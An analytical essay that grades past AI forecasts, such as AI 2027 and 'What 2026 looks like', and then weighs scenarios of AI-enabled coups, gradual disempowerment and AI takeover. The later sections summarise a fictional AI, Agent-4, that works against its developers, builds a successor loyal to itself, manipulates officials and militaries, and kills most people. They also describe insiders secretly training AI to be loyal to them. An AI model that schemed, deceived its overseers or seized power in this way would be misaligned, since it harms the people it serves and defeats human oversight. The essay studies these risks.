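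All four misses probably happened because both groups expected language models to improve more slowly than they did. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

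Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute's explanation is that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

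The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run dangers to trust, but participants with good scores were about as worried about catastrophes by 2100 as those with bad ones. The most and least accurate groups had similar scores, which left little difference in skill to compare with their views. The next questions come due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Another question is how many people in rich countries will be in the labour force, which will be a small test of the old prediction that machines will end work.

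### *What 2026 looks like*

The tournament scored separate questions, but two well-known AI forecasts are written as stories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published the first, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021. He wrote it one year at a time, with each year his best guess at what would follow from the one before, and did not expect every detail to come true (Kokotajlo, 2021).

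In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. Alexander was by then working with Kokotajlo on a new scenario. Kokotajlo went through his own essay with the journalist Clara Collier and judged some of it more harshly than Alexander did. The table combines Alexander's verdicts with those of Kokotajlo and Collier, from Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

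| Claim in the 2021 essay | Type | Date given | What happened | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models will write notes to themselves and work in teams before answering | Capability | 2022–25 | Right | Collier, Kokotajlo |
| AI will play the negotiation game Diplomacy well | Capability | 2025 | Right, but in 2022 | Alexander, Kokotajlo |
| New factories will end the chip shortage | Supply | 2024 | Wrong | Collier, Kokotajlo |
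| Training runs will cost over $100 million, and revenue will cover the cost | Adoption | 2023 | Right | Collier |
| Hundreds of millions of people will talk to chatbots regularly | Adoption | 2026 | Too low: more than a billion do | Kokotajlo |
| The United States will restrict chip sales to China | Policy | 2024 | Right, but in 2022 | Alexander, Collier |
| AI propaganda will become widespread and effective | Adoption and political effect | 2024–26 | Mostly wrong | Alexander, Kokotajlo |
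| Liberals and conservatives will use separate versions of the internet, each with its own AI and censorship | Political effect | 2026 | Wrong | Collier, Kokotajlo |

Kokotajlo had expected governments, parties and companies to use AI to censor and persuade, and people who disliked the result to build their own online worlds. He thought some religious conservatives would even build their own internet. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and some users moved to Truth Social or Bluesky, but their reasons were the owners and their politics and had little to do with AI. Kokotajlo said he would have claimed a success if the split between X and Bluesky had gone further.

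Kokotajlo's explanation is that in 2021 many technology companies were moderating speech in ways that favoured the left, and he assumed this would continue and that AI would make it more effective. The companies then moderated less, and some of their leaders supported Donald Trump. The essay also refers in passing to a Kamala Harris victory in the 2024 election, which she lost. The computing trends he extrapolated mostly held for five years, but the political trends reversed.

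Kokotajlo isn't certain that he was wrong about propaganda, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. His doubt is reasonable for hidden persuasion, which is hard to measure, as are small effects on elections. It doesn't apply to his prediction of a divided internet, because everyone would have noticed the split. Outsiders also can't check his political claim that Chinese leaders would privately bring forward their timetable for taking Taiwan.

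The essay was more restrained about the economy, predicting that AI would have no effect on growth by 2026. That was roughly right, apart from companies' spending on data centres.

Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checked the forecast more systematically. It extracted 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and graded them on the scale that Arb Research had used for Isaac Asimov's predictions.

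| Year | Claims | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, even though 2024 was only three years ahead. On Arb's scale from 0 to 2, these marks average about 1.3, compared with 0.82 for Asimov, who predicted an average of 36 years ahead. Spicer's impression was that specific technical claims did better than claims about society, though he didn't count them separately.

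The grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after talking to Eli Lifland, who published a scenario with Kokotajlo two months later. Some claims, such as "The hype is building", were too vague to be proved wrong. Spicer graded a claim that enthusiasm for AI would start to fade in 2024 as wrong, but one reader thought it was exactly right.

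### The dated claims of *AI 2027*

That scenario was the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two others. It follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over more and more of the company's research. Its political endings start in 2027, so they have not come due, but it makes many claims about 2025 and 2026. *AI 2027* presents these as better grounded than the rest because they mostly continue existing trends.

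The project assessed its own forecasts in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and again in August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Two outside assessments help check these self-assessments. *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original project but expected slower progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared a range of forecasts with results in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

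| Claim in *AI 2027* | Type | Date given | What happened | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will fix 85% of the software problems in a standard test | Capability | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | The authors |
| Models trained to write code will also be good at hacking | Capability | Late 2025 | Right | The authors, FutureSearch |
| The leading company will be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Capability | Late 2025 | Wrong: 0 to 2 months | The authors |
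| AI assistants will be able to do errands online, but few people will use them | Capability and adoption | Mid-2025 | Right | The authors |
| The leading company's revenue will reach $18 billion a year | Adoption | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | The authors |
| It will reach $38 billion a year | Adoption | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Todd |
| The Pentagon will quietly start buying more from the leading company | Adoption | Late 2026 | Early: a $200 million contract in July 2025 | FutureSearch |
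| China will nationalise its AI research and pool its computing power | Political effect | Mid-2026 | Had not happened by August 2026 | The authors |
| AI will become a much bigger public concern | Political effect | 2026 | No rise in the survey they chose | The authors |

The assessments express progress on the technical claims as a percentage of the predicted speed. In the software test, for example, the scenario expected a rise of 13 points, from 72% to 85%, and the best model gained 2.5, a pace of about 19%. The February assessment put the overall pace at about 65%, and the August one put it at 70 to 90%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the August assessment dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

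The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, a simple average of the 15 predictions gave 75%, but seven were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged the categories instead and got a lower figure. That choice lowered their own score, which makes it more credible. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent check made that autumn, was more favourable and put the mid-2025 claims only about a month behind.

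A pace can be calculated for quantities that rise steadily, such as revenue or test scores, but not for a political decision that hasn't been made. China had not decided to nationalise its AI companies, so the forecasters counted that prediction as a miss. They were close on the technical gap, predicting that Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones when the actual gap was about seven. They called public concern their biggest error, though they think AI has become more prominent in ways their survey didn't capture.

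FutureSearch was more impressed by the scenario's political predictions. In May 2027 of the scenario, the leading company sidelines or dismisses staff who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with February 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it had refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge blocked the decision. In both cases, officials or managers treated concern about safety as disloyalty. But the scenario had imagined a quiet partnership between government and the leading company, whereas the actual dispute was fought publicly in court. As with Toffler's books, such matches are easy to find afterwards, and FutureSearch admits that it is hard to measure how accurate a story is.

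FutureSearch's better example is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws by itself, and that this ability had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic at first gave the model to only about 40 organisations. In the scenario, the company keeps a dangerous model to itself for similar reasons, but in January 2027.

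The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) reported the same pattern in April. Of the 53 claims it follows, those about security and government were running early, while most of those about capability were running late.

| Status in April 2026 | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's maintainer adds the first three rows to get 27 claims, or 51%. But "on track" claims have not come true yet, and the list has no category for "wrong", so a failed claim can only be listed as late. The 14 confirmed claims, 26% of the total, are a safer measure of what had come true by then.

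By November the forecasters thought that AI's speed-up of AI research, one of their most important technical predictions, was ahead of schedule. In February they had given this prediction their lowest mark, 17%. One of them explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, and that it had since grown about as fast as they expected. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Using these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of the scenario.

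In August, the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, covers one company, and relies on internal data that outsiders can't fully check. Even so, it changed the forecasters' minds about the next few years.

Their expected dates have moved a long way in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers slipped to late 2029 by the start of 2026, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In November all the authors said that an AI able to replace the company's researchers, a harder test, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but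 a date that has moved by more than a year within months needs a wide margin of error, even now that it has moved closer.

The scenario's predictions for late 2026 include a 30% rise in the stock market over the year, turmoil in the job market for junior programmers and an anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington. None of these can count as wrong before the end of December.

### Surveys and expert panels

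Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress by the end of that year. Most had worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Type | Median forecast | Result |
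|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | Capability | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | Capability | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | Capability | 60% | 72.6% |
| Professional hacking competitions (Cybench) | Capability | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at an annual rate | Adoption | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
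| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | Political effect | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were fairly accurate about capability, much too low on revenue and too high on public concern. A no-change forecast would have been far too low for revenue, which grew nearly fivefold, but about eight times closer than the median forecast for public concern. The survey figure for public concern was about 0.45% in 2024. Respondents who were absorbed in AI may have expected other people to become absorbed too, an error *AI 2027* also made.

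The survey's only other question close to politics was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so there was no result. The median forecasts for increases in three other risk ratings were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three increases happened. Those three forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

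The Forecasting Research Institute has since started an ongoing panel, LEAP, which collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts with results. Most participants expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete programming tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI passed that mark in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Participants also predicted that AI would assist with 4% of people's work by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%.

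Checking a panel's forecasts before their deadlines makes the panel look too cautious. If people forecast $90 billion by December, an underestimate can show up in July, but an overestimate shows up only in December. Todd's list therefore probably exaggerates how one-sided the errors were. Early checking can't explain all the errors, because one of them, the forecast of how much work AI would assist, was for the end of 2025, which had already passed.

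The panel was too cautious about what AI could do and how much companies would earn from it. But most of its members expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

AI researchers have made much larger errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

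The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the next edition grades them. Its editors count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48%. They choose and grade the forecasts themselves, and nobody has compared their record with a baseline. A few of the forecasts are political. One was that opposition to data centres would become an issue in the 2026 American elections and affect the results. It did become an issue, but the editors gave only partial credit because of the claim about the results.

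### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on questions that come due within months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could be due to chance, down from 20 points a year earlier. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close and cites a separate finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that the best systems and skilled people are statistically indistinguishable in accuracy.

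These results are weak evidence about forecasts for decades ahead. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy did not predict their views on long-run risks, and nobody has shown that AI systems are different. AI systems are also hard to test on old questions. If a model has read about India's nuclear tests, researchers can't tell whether it would have predicted them in 1988. They could train a model only on older texts, but it would have less to learn from than the systems that now match professionals.

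## Present scenarios of politics dominated by AI, and the case for and against discounting them

Forecasters could score *AI 2027*'s claims about 2025 and 2026, but nobody can check its political endings yet because they begin in late 2027. Three other scenarios that writers on AI often discuss can't be checked yet either. Power ends up with a small group of people in one, with governments and companies that can safely ignore everyone else in another, and with the AI systems themselves in the third.

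### A coup with few accomplices

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the institute Forethought, published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey, and officials have to keep the country running afterwards. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, roughly as follows:

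1. AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, hackers, officials and strategists.
2. Governments and armies give it much of that work.
3. The systems answer to very few people. A head of state might have them built to obey him alone, a company insider might secretly train them to be loyal to someone, or a handful of people might have sole access to the strongest model.
4. The group uses the systems to take power, and the people who might once have refused to help no longer have a job that matters.

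In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the American president uses an emergency law to take computing power from the weaker AI companies and merge them into the leading one. The merged project answers to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world, and a few could do it by hiding an instruction in the AI's rulebook. Nobody tries, partly because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them.

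### States that no longer need their citizens

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start with large office-based companies and imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year. In this scenario, companies first stop hiring beginners, because that is easier than firing people. As the systems improve, companies lay off junior staff and then managers, until only the top executives remain. A few firms replace even the executives.

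Once companies and governments earn more from capital, natural resources and AI than from people's work, they have less reason to educate people, look after them or listen to them. Drago and Laine compare this with countries rich in oil or minerals, whose rulers don't depend on taxes on work and so can neglect their citizens.

The comparison with oil states gives the scenario some real cases, but the evidence from them is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and in 2011 reported no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that a country's institutions when the money arrives matter a lot. If so, AI wealth would be less of a threat to existing democracies than to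 the chances of existing dictatorships becoming democratic.

Drago and Laine do not think their scenario is inevitable. They expect regulation, unions and cautious managers to slow it down, and they recommend developing AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them.

### Influence that fades without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version in which nobody needs to plan anything. It argues that people keep institutions working in their interest both deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and just by being needed. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that destroys its followers tends to die out.

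AI could weaken this dependence on people even while elections and consumer choice continue. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, write those laws and interpret existing ones. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster ones. Votes would have less effect on what the government did.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where the economy or the state is going. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are flourishing artistically but have little influence in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

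The state could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, much as the Triple Revolution committee proposed in 1964. Kulveit and colleagues think this would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them, so the problem would remain in another form.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), a critique, points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. That is a strong assumption, because people who were losing their incomes would still have votes for some time, and a slump in spending would also hurt the companies that pay for AI. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this with a simplified projection, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Voters might therefore see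 little reason to object until late in the process. If so, good employment figures now are weak evidence against the scenario. But a forecast of good news before disaster is also hard to test in advance.

### A race that leaves AI in charge

The other ending of *AI 2027* is the most detailed of these scenarios. In September 2027, researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. Someone leaks their memo, there is a public outcry, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

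Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4 rather than the company. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials, and those who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. It persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing, and both countries let AI run much of their military build-up. In 2029 they make peace by agreeing to replace their AIs with a shared one, which the AIs proposed and helped design. In 2030 the shared AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

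In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two members switching sides would decide whether humanity survives. The story doesn't predict how such a vote would go, and no forecasting method could. Readers have disagreed about which ending is more believable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Its commentary, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

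Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, published a new report with colleagues in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen called the present course a "really scary status quo". The report lists loss of control, concentrated power and massive job loss among the dangers. It recommends that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each could verify, so that the last stages of development take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

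### What each scenario needs to be true

| Scenario | Capability claim | Adoption claim | Political-effect claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by a small group | AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers | Governments and armies rely on it, and few people control it | The group takes power and keeps it |
| States that don't need citizens | AI can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people | Companies replace staff at every level | Governments stop serving people whose work they no longer tax |
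| Gradual loss of influence | AI is as good as people at work, culture and administration | Companies, officials and consumers hand it their decisions | Institutions stop doing what people want, and people can't correct them |
| Race between powers | AI surpasses the best human researchers and strategists | Leaders trust it with research, advice and weapons | Rival governments race instead of stopping, then lose control to AI |

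All four scenarios depend on a claim of each type, and the political claims have the least support. Politics also matters midway through the race scenario, because the most dangerous models would not exist if the governments agreed to stop.

Only *AI 2027* gives dates, and the AI Futures Project hedges them. The group says that when it published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but its median estimates were somewhat later. It also thinks the rapid progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. It calls its task impossible but still worth attempting, and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go.

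One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is useful to work out specific possibilities even if each one is unlikely. This is a good reason to write detailed scenarios and to avoid treating them as forecasts of what will happen. Readers may find this hard to remember, since Tetlock's experts gave higher probabilities to the same outcomes once he had broken them into stories.

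### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for expecting much slower change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who also doubted that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control of it.

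Their main argument is that the effects of an invention can arrive long after the invention itself. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws then change to make the most of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Capabilities can improve within months, but reorganising an industry can take decades. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are well known.

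*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, gives an example of slow adoption despite instant access. Nearly a year after ChatGPT offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. But the example can also support the opposite conclusion, because the same article reports that the share rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the type of model for the user. Companies can remove some barriers to adoption quickly by changing a product's design, though others, such as laws and institutions, take years to change.

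The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) jokes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals in many areas, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin had a party, a police force and an army. An AI system cleverer than every politician would still need people to give it something similar, which is why the adoption steps in the race scenario are so important.

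These arguments are strongest against Drago and Laine's scenario, which requires companies throughout the economy to reorganise. They are weaker against a coup. Kapoor and Narayanan say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that their argument about slow adoption covers jobs but not deliberate misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change. They were discussing cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the same applies to part of the coup scenario. A few people with a powerful model could break into military computers within days, but if they needed an army of robots, they would have to wait until a government had bought one.

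Narayanan and Kapoor add in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress makes this caveat more important. The estimate is compatible with their view that hospitals, courts and ministries will change slowly even if laboratories speed up. But the scenarios in which a small group or an AI system takes power depend more on what happens inside a few companies and governments than on hospitals and courts.

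They also made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have disproved these predictions or soon will. Neither has clearly failed yet, but AI systems are now about as accurate as professional forecasters, so the first may fail soon. Chatbots have changed people's political opinions in experiments, but those experiments did not test whether people would act against their interests.

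### Which past cases to compare AI with

Discounting the AI scenarios because older ones failed assumes that AI is comparable to earlier technologies. If it belongs with the telephone, radio and the internet, the record suggests that most claims about what it will do to states will be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues think it doesn't belong there, because earlier tools always left people with the parts of the work that required judgement. A calculator does arithmetic but somebody has to know which sum to do, whereas an AI system can increasingly do both. Drago and Laine make the same argument about laptops, which made analysts more productive but couldn't take an instruction in plain English and do the analyst's job.

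This difference is real, and it matters to the political claims because radio helped dictators but could not do the work of a ministry's officials. Sceptics can reply that the 1964 committee made much the same claim about self-regulating machines, just before employment rose strongly.

However, the committee was wrong about what the computers of the 1960s could do, and we can check such claims separately for each generation of machines. AI agents now finish, without help, some programming work that would take a person hours, which no machine in 1964 could do. The committee's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether current scenarios overstate what AI can do. It is better evidence about whether they misjudge how employers and governments will respond, since even people who understood automation well got that wrong.

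According to the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 collapsed between 1950 and 1990. Judged by that record, a coup in the United States or Britain is extremely unlikely. But coups fail in such countries partly because soldiers and officials won't cooperate, and Davidson and colleagues describe what might happen when AI makes their cooperation unnecessary. The old base rate still applies if AI remains dependent on human staff, but not if Davidson and colleagues are right.

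*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects so far that it is like earlier technologies, although the effects could be gradual only at first. The objection is logically sound because both sides expect slow early change, but that also means slow early change can't show that AI is exceptional. Measures for which the two views predict different results would be better evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to AI and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. If most large companies let AI make major decisions without human approval, the comparison with electricity would look much weaker.

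In *AI 2027*, people in late 2027 remember earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true, so they dismiss those who warn that the AI is gathering power. This is a fair reply to the argument that past failures justify discounting new warnings, because a false alarm about a weak system is little evidence about a strong one. But any forecaster who has been wrong can offer the same defence. It is convincing only if the forecaster says which capabilities would make the danger real, so that others can check whether systems have reached them.

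### What the recent errors do and don't support

The strongest recent evidence against discounting these scenarios is that forecasters have mostly underestimated both AI's abilities and AI companies' revenue. Someone who dismissed the scenarios in 2022 because they thought AI would never be good enough should have changed their mind by now.

These errors were about capability and adoption, though. On political questions, such as how worried the public would be, forecasters tended to overestimate. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the same split in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay.

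The evidence therefore supports raising the probability of a scenario's early steps and leaving the probability of its later steps about the same. The effect on the scenario's overall probability can then be calculated.

### Multiplying the steps

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the gradual scenario as a chain in which AI becomes capable, people use it widely, it displaces workers, and they can no longer afford to live. Drago and Laine's scenario can be written as a similar chain with five steps:

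1. AI becomes able to do nearly all paid work.
2. Companies and governments replace most workers with it.
3. Governments come to depend on AI profits instead of taxes on people.
4. Governments stop serving most of their citizens.
5. Citizens fail to prevent this while they still have the means.

The probability of the whole scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps, provided that each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The figures below are invented.

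| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Every step has a 70% chance | 17% |
| Every step has a 60% chance | 8% |
| Every step has an 80% chance | 33% |
| Capability 10%, the other four 70% | 2% |
| Capability 90%, the other four 70% | 22% |
| Capability certain, the other four 70% | 24% |
| Three independent scenarios at 17% each, at least one happens | 42% |

The first row shows that a person can think every step is likely and still think the scenario is unlikely (0.7⁵ is about 0.17). The next two rows show that changing the probability of each step by ten percentage points roughly halves or doubles the result. Nobody can estimate to within ten points the chance that a government will neglect its citizens in circumstances that have never existed.

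Raising only the capability step from 10% to 90% makes the scenario about nine times as likely, and someone who hasn't reconsidered since 2022 has probably underestimated that change. But if the other four steps stay at 70%, the total can't go above 24%, however good AI becomes. Another mathematical breakthrough is little evidence of whether governments would abandon their citizens.

That limit holds only if the probabilities of the other steps stay the same, and they may not, because very capable AI would be more tempting to adopt and harder to resist. If it raised the probability of each of the other steps from 70% to 85%, the total would be about 47% instead of 22%. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute this, since they think most barriers to adoption lie outside the technology. They and the scenario writers disagree largely about whether the later steps depend on the first one.

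Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president, and noted that a 50% chance at each would leave him with about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were not independent. Whatever helped Trump survive the early ones also helped with the rest, so the 50% should have risen after each stage.

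The forecaster also chooses the number of steps. Splitting a 70% step into two should leave the total unchanged, so each half needs about 84%. But people often give each half a figure that sounds reasonable, such as 70% again, and ten steps at 70% multiply to only 3%. A sceptic can reduce almost any scenario to a negligible probability this way.

An alarmist can instead raise the total probability by adding scenarios. Three independent routes at 17% each give a 42% chance that at least one happens, and ten would give 84%. It is right to count all the routes, because showing that one story is improbable does not show that politics will stay as it is. But it is a mistake to treat the routes as independent when they rely on the same technology. The total for three scenarios would fall to 39% if they shared the capability step but were otherwise independent, and to 17% if they shared every step.

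Human coups that use AI and takeovers by AI itself may also make each other more likely. In a discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it while removing the people who could check it. A badly aligned system could then take power for itself, even if the coup's human leaders failed. Measures that prevent one kind of takeover would also help to prevent the other.

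### Acting on an unlikely warning

A government may want to act on a scenario even if it thinks it improbable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a small group will permanently seize power, and some measure would cut that to 4%. The measure is worth taking if the seizure would be more than a hundred times as bad as the measure's cost. If the chance were only 0.5%, and the measure again removed a fifth of it, the seizure would have to be more than a thousand times as bad. Discounting the forecast tenfold greatly weakens the case for expensive measures, but it may not affect the case for cheap ones.

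This reasoning can justify too much, since almost any imagined catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh a small probability. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their 2026 essay that precautions against AI would also do large and lasting harm. To contain dangerous capabilities, governments would have to decide who may publish and use powerful models, and would probably have to do it again for the next technology. American officials once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, and encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting AI models would delay the spread of their capabilities by a few months at most. They would rather invest in resilience by improving the defences of hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which would help against any attacker.

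A precaution against one scenario can make another more likely. In the slowdown ending, the merger that keeps AI under control gives ten to twenty people the means to take over the world. Drago and Laine worry about the same thing, and favour hardening society against attacks partly because it would weaken the argument for putting AI under central control.

The choice of measures may therefore matter as much as the probability of these scenarios. Independent checks for hidden loyalties in AI models would make a coup or an AI takeover harder, and they would have few downsides even if both turned out to be very unlikely. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt most of these scenarios, but they agree with many people who fear them that AI companies should be more transparent and accept outside audits. The decade-long slowdown that Larsen and colleagues propose would delay new medicines and other benefits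 worldwide and would need a treaty between rivals. Such a slowdown is much harder to justify to someone who puts the danger at 0.5% than to someone who puts it at 40%.
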